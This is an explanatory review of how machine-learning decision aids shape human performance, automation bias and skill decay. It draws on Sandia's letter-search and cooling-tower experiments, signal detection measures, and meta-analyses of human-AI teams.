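# How machine-learning aids affect human performance, vigilance and skill in specialist and general tasks

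## What the aids do and how their effects on people are measured

Machine-learning aids are programs that have learned from examples to recognise or predict something, and that pass the result to a person who makes the final decision. A hospital system outlines a suspicious patch on a mammogram, the X-ray used to screen for breast cancer. Other aids flag a possible knife in a suitcase, suggest a label for a document, estimate a risk, or write an answer that the person can accept, edit or reject. Organisations keep a person involved because no model is right every time, and in some fields because law or professional ethics requires it.

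Psychologists studied such arrangements, especially in aviation, long before machine learning was involved. Autopilots made flying safer by sparing pilots hours of unbroken attention. But Macnamara, Berber and colleagues (2024), in *Does using artificial intelligence assistance accelerate skill decay and hinder skill development*, recount how a rise in near misses and other evidence of declining manual skill led the US Federal Aviation Administration to recommend that pilots periodically fly by hand. An aid's benefit while it works is separate from any harm to people's performance once it stops, and a study can measure one without the other.

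### One aided decision

*Effects of machine learning errors on human decision-making* (Matzen, Gastelum and colleagues, 2024) describes online experiments, run by Sandia National Laboratories, in which participants search for a target with help from an algorithm. Each picture shows ten letter-like shapes on a cloudy grey background. The target is a T with a centred crossbar, while the other shapes have off-centre crossbars and look more like Ls. Participants are told that the algorithm puts a blue box around any shape it classes as a T, adds no box if it finds none, and may sometimes be wrong. They click "Target Present" or "Target Absent", see a black rectangle for a fifth of a second, and move to the next picture without being told whether they were right. An answer is correct if it matches the contents of the picture, regardless of where any box appears.

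The experimenters simulated the aid by deciding where to put each blue box themselves instead of using an algorithm. They had good reason to, because a real model tends to fail on images that differ from the ones it gets right. If those images are also less clear, nobody can tell whether people made mistakes because of the aid's error or because the image was hard to see. The drawback is that errors planted by an experimenter may not resemble those of a working system.

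People find it harder to catch a target that the aid left unmarked than a mark in the wrong place. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, in *Cognitive Impacts of Computer Vision-Based Decision Support*, attribute this to the difference in the work required. A participant can check a single shape when the aid has drawn a box, but otherwise has to search all ten shapes or trust that there is no target.

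### Four questions with separate answers

- Aided accuracy: does the person decide better with the aid than without it?
- Catching errors: when the aid is wrong, does the person notice?
- Unaided skill: after a period of work with the aid, how well does the person do the task alone?
- Carry-over: does any gain or loss show up in other tasks?

In an invented example, a ranger sorts aerial photographs of a beach by whether they show a seal pup. Working alone, she sorts 80 in 100 correctly. Her agency gives her an aid that is right on 90 in 100, and with it her accuracy rises to 88. But she corrects only 3 of the 10 photographs the aid gets wrong, although before she had it she was right on 7 in 10 photographs of the same difficulty. Six months later the aid breaks down, and she sorts only 74 in 100 correctly on her own, though she proofreads the agency's newsletter that week as well as she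 always did.

A manager who saw only her score of 88 with the aid would call it a success, but a trainer who saw only her 74 without it would want it removed. Her proofreading is unchanged, so neither has grounds to think the aid weakened her mental abilities in general. If six months of well-placed boxes had instead taught her what a pup looks like from the air, she might have scored 85 alone and the same 88 with the aid.

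### Specialist tasks and tasks anyone can do

Gastelum and colleagues used photographs of hyperboloid cooling towers for a domain-specific task, one that rewards specialist knowledge. Nuclear specialists know these tall, waisted concrete towers, found at some power stations, well, but other people may confuse them with smokestacks. The letter search is domain-general because people can do it without particular expertise, although it draws on the same basic visual search processes as the specialist work.

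General tasks need no expertise, but they are not tests of general mental ability. Psychologists use that phrase for capacities that matter in many activities, such as working memory (holding information in mind while using it) and fluid intelligence (reasoning through unfamiliar problems). Macnamara and colleagues cite studies in which such capacities predicted how well people sight-read music, play poker or learn the piano. Getting faster at finding Ts, or worse at it after months with an aid, shows a change in that skill only, so a researcher who suspects a wider loss has to measure reasoning or memory directly.

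### Hits, misses and what they hide

In a search task, the aid's output can relate to the truth in five ways. The last column of the table shows the answer of someone who relies only on the aid.

| Contents of the image | Aid's output | Name for the aid's outcome | Answer of a person who only follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | Marks the target | Hit | "Present", correct |
| Target | Marks nothing | Miss | "Absent", wrong |
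| No target | Marks a non-target | False alarm | "Present", wrong |
| No target | Marks nothing | Correct rejection | "Absent", correct |
| Target | Marks a non-target elsewhere | Combined error | "Present", correct by luck |

When the aid makes the combined error in the letter task, a participant who accepts the misplaced box without checking it is still scored as correct, because there is a T elsewhere in the picture. An airport officer who did the same would be inspecting the wrong object.

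The first four names also describe the person's own answers, so it must be clear whether a "miss" is the person's or the aid's. No single rate is enough to judge a person by. Some of Matzen's participants clicked "present" on every image. They would have found every target and, because 60% of the images held one, scored 60% correct without searching.

Signal detection theory separates the ability to tell targets from non-targets from the readiness to say "target". It treats each image as giving the viewer some amount of evidence that a target is there. Images with targets give more on average, but the evidence is noisy, so the two bell curves (one for target images, one for empty ones) overlap. The viewer sets a threshold, the criterion, and says "present" whenever the evidence exceeds it. Two measures follow:

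d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −[z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about +1 and 16% becomes about −1. The first measure, sensitivity, is the distance between the centres of the two curves, as Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019) explain in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*. The second, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between the curves. A positive c means a tendency to answer "no". *Pre-stimulus beta power mediates explicit and implicit perceptual biases*, a study of perception, interprets it the same way.

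For a worked example, take the people who searched for Ts with no aid at all. Gastelum and colleagues report that on average they found 72% of the targets and rightly rejected 90% of the empty images. With 72 target images and 48 empty ones, the mix in Matzen's experiments, those rates come to roughly these counts:

| | Answer "present" | Answer "absent" |
|---|---|---|
| 72 images with a target | 52 hits | 20 misses |
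| 48 images without one | 5 false alarms | 43 correct rejections |

The false-alarm rate is 10%. Since z(0.72) is 0.58 and z(0.10) is −1.28, d' is 0.58 + 1.28, or about 1.86, and c is −(0.58 − 1.28)/2, or about 0.35. A d' of 0 would mean guessing and a d' of 5 near-perfect performance, so a searcher with a d' of 1.86 can see a real difference but is often unsure. The c of 0.35 means that the searcher is cautious and needs somewhat more evidence than the midpoint before clicking "present". An unbiased searcher with the same sensitivity would find about 82% of the targets but would also raise false alarms on about 18% of the empty images.

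The distinction matters most for vigilance, sustained attention to rare events. People who watch for rare targets find fewer of them as time passes, and researchers have usually attributed this "vigilance decrement" to fading sensitivity. Skinner and Giesbrecht (2025) argue in *Beyond detection rate* that a falling hit rate cannot show whether sensitivity or willingness to say "present" has changed. Suppose our searcher's hits drop from 72% to 60%. If false alarms stay at 10%, d' has fallen to about 1.53 and the searcher has become worse at telling whether a target is there. If false alarms drop to about 5%, d' has not changed and the searcher has only become more reluctant to say "present", which would call for different training.

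The formulas assume that the two curves are equally wide, which is often untrue in real searches. Sterchi and colleagues asked 31 airport screeners to inspect baggage images, once as usual and once with a greater readiness to call a bag suspicious. The screeners' d' fell under the second instruction, although their ability had not changed. Prohibited items vary in how hard they are to see, which probably widens the curve for target images. The researchers recommend reporting d' alongside d<sub>a</sub>, a variant that allows for unequal widths. Aids shift people's thresholds, so a small change in d' between aided and unaided work is weak evidence when c has also changed.

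### Two benchmarks for aided accuracy

Whether an aid "helps" depends on what the aided person is compared with. Doing better than the same person unaided is often an easy test to pass. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that when the aid is more accurate than the person, the person can improve simply by copying it, which leaves open why the person is needed. For this reason, the other benchmark is the aid working alone.

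People using an aid are usually more accurate than they are alone, but less accurate than the aid itself. Patton, Wickens and colleagues (2023) describe this as the general finding in *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, and their own experiment fits it. Participants steered a ship on a screen and tried to work out which of six other ships was hunting or shadowing them, while an aid highlighted the most likely suspect. With the aid, they were right on 75% of trials, well above their unaided score but below the aid's 87%.

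Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments, most of them with AI that did not generate text or images. They measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two averages in units of standard deviation. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23). The same researchers' *AutoAnalysis* (2026) reviewed generative AI, using almost entirely different studies. People with AI outperformed people alone by 0.53 across 1,955 measured effects. They fell short of the better of the two alone by 0.35 across the 171 effects for which experimenters had also tested the AI by itself. Results varied greatly between experiments in both reviews, so neither average predicts much about a particular workplace.

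Some of that variation may depend on how good people are at the task without help. One experiment in the 2024 review used the same set-up for several tasks. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 69%. When identifying birds, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI 73%, and the two together 90%. The reviewers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to overrule the machine. Practice at overruling may matter too. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the papers in the 2024 review, found that most experiments gave participants little chance to learn when the AI was reliable. It also found tentative evidence that results were better when people saw how their decisions turned out.

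People using an aid that is more accurate than they are still fall short of its performance, largely because they overrule it too often. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, had people judge whether speckled images were mostly orange or mostly blue, and told them that the aid was right 93% of the time. With orange counted as the target, the aid raised their hit rate from 82% to 90% and lowered their false alarm rate from 14% to 10%. Copying the aid every time would have given about 93% and 7%. The researchers calculated that an ideal combination of both judgements would have done better still, with a d' about one full unit higher than participants achieved. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), an experiment with 127 people, found that the gap between actual and best possible performance was widest when the aid was most reliable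 and the task hardest, which is when deferring would have helped most.

### Compliance, reliance and automation bias

People can depend on an aid too little overall and still follow it into its mistakes, which is easier to understand if dependence is split into compliance and reliance. Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler, in *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning*, define compliance as the tendency to act when the aid gives a signal, and reliance as the tendency not to act as long as it gives none. Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, favour these terms because they describe behaviour that an observer can record, whereas trust is hard to measure and predicts behaviour poorly. For example, people have reported high trust in a machine and then switched to manual control.

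Too much compliance leads a person to repeat the aid's false alarms, and too much reliance leads them to repeat its misses. Participants who searched mammograms in *The message matters* made both kinds of error.

How much reliance on an aid is too much depends on prevalence, the share of cases that contain a target. For example, an aid might mark 90% of targets and 10% of empty images. If 60% of images contain a target, a mark is right about 93% of the time, and following it is sensible. If only 1% do, 1,000 images contain 10 targets, and the aid marks 9 of them along with 99 empty images. A mark is then right about one time in twelve, while 891 of the 892 unmarked images are empty. A screener has good reason to doubt the marks and to trust that unmarked images are empty, but that trust leads the screener to miss the one target the aid did not mark.

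Automation bias means accepting an aid's suggestion, or the absence of one, instead of checking the evidence. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* describes clinicians who stop looking for confirmation once the system has produced a result. The effect is reportedly strongest when the system classes a case as normal.

A person who checks carefully will still agree with a good aid most of the time, so agreement alone does not prove bias. Patton's participants chose the highlighted ship on 87% of trials, which could reflect either careful checking or bias toward the aid. Trials on which the aid was wrong are more informative, and participants followed it on 71% of those. Even this figure needs to be compared with unaided answers to the same cases, because people get some cases wrong with or without help.

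### Skill without the aid, and other tasks

Macnamara and colleagues observe that automation bias disappears when the aid is removed. However, the person may no longer be able to do the task alone. A withdrawal test checks for this by measuring unaided performance after a period of aided work.

A poor result can reflect skill decay, the loss of an ability the person once had, or lost learning, the failure to gain an ability that practice would have built. Medical writers use other terms for much the same distinction. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* calls them "deskilling" and "never-skilling", and adds "mis-skilling" for learning the aid's errors as if they were knowledge. *AI-induced deskilling in medicine* calls the missed practice "upskilling inhibition". Researchers need a person's own earlier score to show decay, but they need a comparison with learners who practised unaided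 to show lost learning, because a trainee can improve every month with an aid and still end up less skilled than ordinary practice would have made them.

Some skills in a job can decay more than others. Macnamara and colleagues describe a study of airline pilots who had trained by hand and then flown mostly on autopilot. Their instrument scanning and manual control were rusty but largely intact, but they had lost the ability to keep track of the aircraft's position, remember the next step and recognise a failed instrument. From this, Macnamara and colleagues argue that AI assistants should erode skill faster than autopilots do because they take over judgement, and that experts may not notice because their assisted results stay good. The argument is plausible, but in 2024 they knew of no research that had tested it on AI assistants.

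Patton's ship experiment also included a small test of what happened when the aid was removed. After 16 aided trials, participants did worse on two final unaided trials than on the eight unaided trials at the start, although practice alone should have improved their performance. But with only two final trials per person and no group that worked without the aid throughout, the drop is a reason for concern rather than a reliable estimate of the aid's effect.

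A gain or loss from using an aid can carry over to other tasks. In near transfer, it shows up in a very similar task, as when our ranger, rusty at sorting photographs of seal pups, also does badly on photographs of a different beach. In far transfer, it would show up in a markedly different task, such as her proofreading. A near effect is poor evidence for a far one, because two photograph-sorting jobs share most of their component skills and proofreading shares few of them. Showing that an aid has changed how people think in general therefore requires scores on the distant task itself.

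## Finding letters with a simulated aid

Matzen and colleagues ran their letter-search experiment five times, with different people each time. The results are evidence about whether people decide better with an aid and whether they catch its errors, but not about what happens to people's own skill, because nobody in the study worked with the aid and then without it.

### Five experiments with the same letters

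Every participant judged 120 images, 72 of which contained a T. The shapes came in four shades of grey, so some stood out from the cloudy background and others were barely visible. To keep the different kinds of trial equally hard, the experimenters built the images in matched sets, with a T in one image where another had an L of the same shade. Fainter letters therefore can't explain any difference in how often people catch each kind of error.

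The participants were workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small online tasks for pay. They earned $2, with no bonus for accuracy. Ten extra screens only showed which button to click. The researchers dropped anyone who got three or more of these wrong or scored below 60% on the search.

| Experiment | People analysed | What the researchers changed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37 | Nothing; participants searched without an aid |
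| 2 | 208 | The aid's accuracy, from 50% to 95% |
| 3 | 587 | The mix of misses, false alarms and combined errors |
| 4 | 303 | Which images the instructions called most important |
| 5 | 300 | Which of the aid's errors the instructions warned about |

Without an aid, people classified 80.2% of the images correctly and found about 74% of the Ts, slightly more than the 72% Gastelum and colleagues reported for unaided searchers. They took about five seconds per image. When they missed a T, they had usually searched longer than when they found one, so most of these misses do not seem to be due to carelessness.

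Eye movements help to explain why people can search for several seconds and still miss a T. *Errors in visual search* (Li, Wolfe and Hulleman, 2025) tracked the gaze of 20 students looking for a T among 24 letters. In some displays a yellow square surrounded every letter. The squares did not indicate which letter was the T, but they helped students miss fewer of the faintest Ts, mainly by getting them to look at places they otherwise skipped. Drawing the eye to a faint letter therefore helps even without identifying the T. Sandia's blue boxes also drew the eye, but they marked a particular letter as the T, and the absence of a box implied that the image held none.

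### What changed as the aid became more accurate

In Experiment 2, six groups of about 35 people used aids that were right on 50%, 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% or 95% of the images. Each aid's errors were one-third misses, one-third false alarms and one-third combined errors. Overall, people performed better and faster with more accurate aids.

Much of that improvement occurred because people in every group were almost always right when the aid was right, and a more accurate aid was right on more images. The 50% aid was wrong on 60 images and the 95% aid on only six. A group with a more accurate aid could therefore overlook a larger share of the aid's errors and still score higher.

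A useful comparison is the score of somebody who only copies the aid. This score is higher than the aid's own accuracy because some combined errors come out right by luck.

| Aid's accuracy | Errors of each kind | Score from copying the aid | Participants' average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20 | 67% | 87% |
| 60% | 16 | 73% | 88% |
| 70% | 12 | 80% | 91% |
| 80% | 8 | 87% | 93% |
| 90% | 4 | 93% | 96% |
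| 95% | 2 | 97% | 97% |

With the worst aid, people scored 20 points higher than they would have by copying its answers, but with the best aid they scored about the same as if they had copied. An employer who looked only at the 97% could not tell whether the person was contributing anything.

People often missed Ts that the aid had left unmarked. They found 66% of them with the 70% aid, 67% with the 80% aid and 52% with the 90% aid, compared with 74% for people searching without an aid. Unaided searchers have to look at every image. With an aid, an image without a box looks as though somebody has already searched it, and it usually has no T. Every group saw 48 images without a box. With the 50% aid, 20 of them hid a T, so they were worth searching. With the 95% aid only two did, so a participant who skipped all 48 would have saved several minutes and got only two of them wrong.

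False alarms should have been much easier to catch, since people only had to glance inside the box. (A glance helped novices less when they had to judge whether the tower in the box was a cooling tower.) People rejected nearly all the false boxes with the 50% aid, but accepted significantly more of them with the 95% aid. Every group saw 72 boxes, of which 40 were wrong with the 50% aid and four with the 95% aid. People using the 50% aid often found errors, while those using the 95% aid could see dozens of correct boxes before a false one, and some had stopped looking inside. They missed rare errors much as people miss rare targets when working without an aid. The size of this effect is uncertain, because each person in the 95% group saw only two plain false alarms.

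*Not All Errors Are Created Equal* (Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues, 2021) compared the aided groups with unaided searchers. False boxes on images with no target lowered people's accuracy only when the aid was at its most accurate, but targets the aid failed to mark lowered it at every level of aid accuracy.

### An aid that is right half the time

At the end of the task, participants estimated how often the aid had been right. In the 50% group, those estimates went along with large differences in performance. Everyone did equally well on the 60 images where the aid was right, scoring 98.8%. On the 60 where it was wrong, people who had judged its accuracy correctly scored 85.0% and people who had overestimated it scored 67.0%. Converted into numbers of images, the results look like this:

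| Estimate of the aid's accuracy | Correct when the aid was right (of 60) | Correct when it was wrong (of 60) | Total (of 120) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 59.3 | 51.0 | 110.3, or 92% |
| Too low | 59.3 | 47.1 | 106.4, or 89% |
| Too high | 59.3 | 40.2 | 99.5, or 83% |

Nearly all the difference comes from images that contained a T. Of the 60 wrong outputs, 20 were false alarms, and all three groups rejected almost every one. If we credit each group with all 20, the people who overestimated the aid were right on about 20 of the other 40 images, compared with 31 for those who judged it correctly. Those who overestimated it had looked inside the boxes but not at the rest of the image.

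People estimated how good the aid was after the task, so their searching may have affected their estimates rather than the reverse. Someone who noticed few errors had reason to think the aid was good. The comparison therefore doesn't show that people would search harder if told how poor the aid was. It was also exploratory and split a group of about 35 people into three.

Even this aid appears to have helped, since the 50% group averaged 87% and the unaided group 80%. Based on this result, Gastelum and colleagues advised developers of tools for nuclear inspectors to aim for reasonable accuracy and not to strive for small increases beyond that.

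The comparison behind this advice is unfair because the two groups came from different pools of workers. In Experiment 1, the researchers excluded 21 people who were answering more or less at random. For Experiment 2, they therefore admitted only "masters", workers whom Mechanical Turk recognises for consistently good work. There were too few masters to fill the larger experiments, so Experiments 3 to 5 went back to ordinary workers.

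That change makes it possible to estimate how much the choice of workers mattered. Experiment 4 reused the images from Experiment 2 for the 70%, 80% and 90% aids, and one set of participants got only an extra reminder to classify every image correctly. With the 70% aid, these ordinary workers scored 83%, whereas masters had scored 91% with the same aid and images. This eight-point gap is about as large as the seven-point benefit that the 50% aid seemed to bring. Nobody tested masters without an aid or ordinary workers with the 50% aid, so the five experiments do not establish that such a poor aid helps. The evidence that the 90% aid helps is much stronger, because ordinary workers scored between 91% and 95% with it in every version of the task.

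Two other experiments compared aided and unaided searchers more directly. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues (2020) displayed the output of a deliberately poor aid in several ways, including boxes, heat maps and text, and also had people search with no aid. Five of the aid's seven kinds of output were wrong. People found over 90% of the targets that the aid marked, compared with 74% unaided. They also found 75% of the targets it missed, about the same as without it. Their accuracy fell below the unaided level only when the aid missed the target and marked something else, in which case they found about 68%.

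In *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search*, Moher, Delos Reyes and Drew (2024) randomly assigned 163 people to search with a good aid, a poor one or none, so the groups did not come from different participant pools. Participants looked for a T among twelve letters, and a third of the displays contained one. In those displays, a red circle surrounded the T 75% of the time for one group and 25% of the time for another, and otherwise surrounded the wrong letter. The good aid raised the share of targets found from 63% to 78%. People with the poor aid found 67%, which was not a reliable improvement over searching unaided.

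The more accurate aid did more harm when it circled the wrong letter. In those cases, people using the 75% aid found only 42% of the targets, while people using the 25% aid found 62%, about the same as people with no aid. Both groups received the same instructions, which did not mention accuracy, so people must have learned from experience how much to rely on the circles.

Sandia's 50% aid marked 32 of the 72 targets, or 44%, which is between these two. A poor aid can help if it marks enough targets that people would otherwise miss and people keep searching when it marks nothing. It is unclear whether an aid as poor as Sandia's meets both conditions.

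### Errors that people notice and errors they do not

In Experiment 3, Matzen and colleagues gave some participants an aid whose errors were all of one kind, and others an aid that made misses and false alarms in different proportions. The table shows how often people answered correctly when the aid made these errors, for the least and most accurate aids.

| Mix of the aid's errors | False alarms, 70% aid | False alarms, 90% aid | Misses, 70% aid | Misses, 90% aid |
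|---|---|---|---|---|
| All false alarms | 78% | 64% | – | – |
| Two-thirds false alarms | 58% | 89% | 44% | 44% |
| Half and half | 66% | 62% | 41% | 36% |
| One-third false alarms | 69% | 50% | 46% | 26% |
| All misses | – | – | 48% | 37% |

People found fewer than half of the unmarked targets in every row, even when the aid made no other kind of error. Response times suggest that people failed to catch the aid's misses and false alarms for different reasons. Those who accepted a false box did so quickly, but those who overlooked an unmarked T took about as long as those who found it, apparently because they had searched for it without success.

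The averages for false alarms also hide a split between people. When all the aid's errors were false alarms, most participants caught all or nearly all of them, but a minority caught hardly any. That minority was five people with the 70% aid and eleven with the 90% aid, out of about 30 in each group. The more accurate aid seems to have led more people to copy its answers, while the rest went on checking as before.

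The rule for excluding careless participants may have missed some who simply copied the aid. In Experiment 1, anyone who did not search was likely to score below 60% and be excluded. With an aid, a person could pass by copying every output without searching. The researchers excluded 36% of participants in Experiment 1 but only 12% or 13% in Experiments 3 to 5. The low detection rates in the later experiments therefore include some people who were not trying, and comparing those rates with the unaided 74% exaggerates the harm done by the aid. The masters in Experiment 2 are better evidence of harm, because they were a more select group than the unaided searchers and still found fewer of the unmarked targets.

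False alarms may have helped people notice the aid's errors. With the 90% aid, people caught 89% of the false alarms when these made up two-thirds of the errors, but only 50% when they made up one-third. They also caught more of the misses when false alarms were more common, 44% compared with 26%, though that difference could be chance. Matzen and colleagues suggest that false boxes, which were easy to spot, reminded people that the aid could be wrong.

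If that is right, designers could set an aid to mark doubtful objects as well as likely ones. Gastelum and colleagues recommend this for nuclear inspection, where missing something is worse than checking a false lead. The letter task is a favorable test of this idea, however, because checking a false box takes only a second or two and most images contain a target. Matzen and colleagues cite an experiment in which people monitored a system while doing a tracking task. Frequent false alarms interrupted them so much that they did worse than with an aid that tended to miss things.

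In Experiment 3, the effect of a better aid on how many errors people caught depended on which type of error was more common. When most errors were misses, people found significantly fewer of them with the 90% aid than with the 70% aid. When most were false alarms, people caught significantly more of them with the 90% aid (89%) than with the 70% aid (58%). The pattern in Experiment 2, where people overlooked more errors as the aid improved, therefore does not always hold.

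### Telling people what to look for

If people overlook an aid's errors because they don't expect them, a warning should help. Experiments 4 and 5 tested this by adding a warning screen to the instructions.

In Experiment 4 the extra screen was about the images. It said that the most important thing was to get the images with a T right, or the images without one, or all of them. Stressing the images without a T made a difference to how many unmarked targets people found:

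| Most important images | 70% aid | 80% aid | 90% aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| All images | 28% | 20% | 30% |
| Images with a T | 28% | 29% | 35% |
| Images without a T | 51% | 36% | 38% |

This happened because participants could not tell in advance which images without a box contained a T. An image with an unmarked T looked like an image with no T, so people who wanted to get the no-T images right searched both more carefully. They also spent longer on the unboxed images they got wrong, which suggests that they had looked for a T and not simply agreed with the aid. None of the three instructions reliably changed how many false alarms people caught.

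In Experiment 5, the extra screen told people to look out for the aid's misses, its false alarms, or errors of any kind. People warned about misses found only 30% to 32% of the unmarked targets, no better than the other groups. Warning people specifically about false alarms did not reliably help them catch false alarms either.

People who had read the general warning found 35% to 41% of the unmarked targets, while those in Experiment 4 who had read only the reminder to classify every image correctly found 20% to 30%. The warned group also caught more of the false alarms. Both differences were statistically significant when the researchers combined the three levels of accuracy.

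Perhaps a warning about misses fails because it gives people nothing definite to do. The aid's misses look the same as its correct rejections until somebody finds the T. "Get the images without a T right" directs people to a group of images they can pick out at once, or think they can, and that group contains the misses. This explanation fits the results, but the researchers did not test it separately. Even with the most successful instruction, people overlooked about half of the unmarked targets with the 70% aid and more than 60% with the other two. The participants had little reason to try hard, and professionals with more at stake might respond differently to the same instructions.

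### Right answers from wrong boxes

The scores for combined errors are the least trustworthy numbers in these experiments, because a participant who accepts the wrong box without checking it still gets the point. A more careful participant may see that the box contains an L, search the other nine shapes, miss a faint T and click "absent". She gets no point, even though she noticed the aid's error.

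In Experiment 3, some participants used an aid that made only combined errors. As a group, they scored 87%, 93% and 94% with the 70%, 80% and 90% versions, but they would have earned a perfect score by copying the aid. With the 90% aid, their correct answers to the combined errors were also faster than their wrong ones, as would be expected if some of them had just accepted the box.

In Experiment 4, people caught fewer plain false alarms with the 80% aid than with the 90% aid, but they scored higher on the combined errors. In Experiment 5, people with the 70% aid did worst on the plain false alarms and best on the combined errors. This pattern would be expected if these groups accepted more wrong boxes, because doing so would lower their scores when the rest of the image had no T and raise them when it did.

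Matzen and colleagues recognised the difficulty and left combined errors out when they compared the two experiments, but the overall scores still include them. The experimenters could have told who had found the T if participants had clicked on it instead of on a "Target Present" button.

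## Finding cooling towers: novices and nuclear experts

In the letter search, anyone who looks inside a blue box can tell whether it holds a T. But the Sandia team was doing this research for nuclear inspectors and analysts, who often have to recognise things that most people have never studied. The team therefore ran another version of the search with photographs of cooling towers, and gave it to online workers and a few nuclear specialists.

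### What safeguards analysts look for

Nuclear safeguards are the checks the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to verify that countries use nuclear energy peacefully. According to *When Does Seeing Become Believing?* (Matzen, 2022), safeguards should detect the diversion of nuclear material, the misuse of nuclear facilities, and the development of facilities that inspectors do not know about. Diversion matters, according to PNNL (2022), a US national laboratory, because reprocessing plants turn used reactor fuel into compounds for new fuel, and those compounds contain uranium and plutonium that could be used in weapons instead.

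Much of the evidence is visual, including satellite images, footage from cameras inside plants, and photographs on public websites. Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues say in *Evaluating The Cognitive Impacts Of Errors From Analytical Tools* that the data are growing too fast for people to review without algorithms. Researchers have responded with models that follow containers through camera footage, spot changes at a site in overhead images, or estimate from public photographs whether a nuclear plant is running.

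A cooling tower is useful as a clue to what a plant is doing. Gastelum (2020), in *Deep Learning Models are Only As Good as Their Users*, separates three ways this clue can fail. The model may fail to recognise a tower or to detect whether steam is rising from it. The steam may be a poor guide to the plant's activity. Or the analyst may misread the model's output, which is the failure the Sandia experiments examine.

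A false alarm wastes some of an analyst's time, but a missed facility could let a country make material for weapons without inspectors knowing. According to Gastelum and colleagues, the IAEA's Department of Safeguards has declared "zero tolerance for false negatives" (misses) in some of these tools. They add that no model or analyst will ever be perfect, so it matters in practice how many of a model's misses a person can catch.

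### The same experiment with photographs

*The Cognitive Effects of Machine Learning Aid in Domain-Specific and Domain-General Tasks* (Divis, Howell and colleagues, 2022) compared the letter search with a search for hyperboloid cooling towers in photographs from public sources such as Flickr. Some photographs contained a cooling tower, and others contained only things that resemble one, such as windmills, smokestacks, or plumes of steam whose source was out of view.

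One version of the task had no aid, and the other had a simulated aid that was right on 80% of the photographs. The aid's errors were again misses, false alarms and combined errors.

Gastelum and colleagues presented the tower results at an IAEA symposium as bar charts without printed values. They did not say how many people took part, and described the specialists, nuclear fuel cycle experts from Sandia, only as "a small number". The directions of the effects are therefore clearer than their sizes. The table compares these effects with those in the letter search, for which Matzen and colleagues give exact figures with an 80% aid.

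| Aid's output | Letter search, online workers | Towers, online novices | Towers, Sandia experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Better than unaided | Better, mostly when the aid marked a tower | Better |
| False alarm | 97% right (about 90% unaided) | Worse than unaided | No worse |
| Miss | 67% right (72–74% unaided) | Worse than unaided | About the same |
| Combined error | Worse than unaided | Little apparent harm | – |

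The tasks differed most clearly in how false alarms affected people. In the letter search, a false box from the 80% aid did not hurt people's performance. Online workers searching for cooling towers often accepted the false boxes, and they did worse on those photographs than people with no aid.

The false boxes did enough damage that average accuracy across all the photographs without a tower was lower with the aid than without it (Gastelum, Divis and colleagues, 2021, *User Performance Differences in Domain-General and Domain-Specific Interactions with ML*). In the letter search, an 80% aid drew a false box on 8 of the 48 images without a target and correctly left the other 40 unmarked. If the tower experiment had the same mix, novices must have lost more than five points on the falsely boxed photographs for every point they gained on the rest for the average to fall.

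Combined errors had the opposite pattern. They significantly lowered accuracy in the letter search, but Gastelum and colleagues wrote that the harm "appears mitigated" in the tower task.

The experts were more accurate with the aid when it was right, including when it correctly drew no box. A photograph with no box looks the same with or without the aid, so the improvement presumably came from knowing that the aid had detected no tower. When the aid was wrong, the experts were about as accurate as without it. They were better at rejecting false boxes than at finding towers the aid had missed, as people were in the letter search.

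### Why the false boxes fooled novices

Gastelum and colleagues attribute the difference to expertise. A novice who sees a wide smokestack inside a box may not know whether it is a cooling tower, and in that case the box is the best information she has.

Accepting it can even be sensible. In the letter experiments, the 80% aid drew 72 boxes, 56 on real targets and 16 on something else. Suppose two people inspect the same number of boxes in a search for cooling towers. One can tell a cooling tower from other structures 65% of the time, and the other 95%.

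| Person judges correctly | Boxes the person doubts | Doubted boxes that are really wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 65% of structures | 30 | 10 |
| 95% of structures | 18 | 15 |

If both people overruled the aid whenever they had doubts, the first would be right one time in three and the second five times in six. The break-even point is an accuracy of 78%, the share of boxes that are on real targets. A novice below that level who defers to the aid loses on the false boxes but gains more on the correct ones, which fits the finding that novices benefited most when the aid marked a real tower. Accepting the box without looking would produce the same answers, so accuracy alone is not enough to tell whether a novice defers for good reason or has automation bias.

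Gastelum, Matzen and colleagues report in *Assessing Cognitive Impacts of Errors from Machine Learning and Deep Learning Models* that novices relied on the aid more than experts did on the most challenging photographs. This suggests that many novices did look at the photographs and deferred to the aid when they could not decide, since we would expect careless participants to follow it on easy and hard photographs alike.

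The photographs themselves may also have been ambiguous. On one of their slides, Gastelum and colleagues say that identifying cooling towers "could be subjective". If a plume rises from behind a hill, a person might reasonably take it as evidence of a tower, and a box around it might persuade them. The experimenters would then count a difference of opinion as an error. Divis and colleagues conclude that developers should test an aid in the setting where people will use it, especially when the targets are vague or ill-defined. But the experts judged the same photographs and rejected the false boxes well enough, so ambiguity can't be the whole explanation, and much must have depended on what the viewer knew.

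Combined errors probably had only a mild effect because of the scoring, as in the letter search. Novices tend to accept wrong boxes, which loses them points on false alarms but gains them points here. It seems less likely that they noticed the real tower themselves, although a cooling tower is large and a photograph may hold fewer candidates than ten scattered letters. When the aid missed a tower and drew no box, novices overlooked more towers than people working unaided, and it would be odd if a misleading box made towers easier to find than no box.

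### How much the expert result can bear

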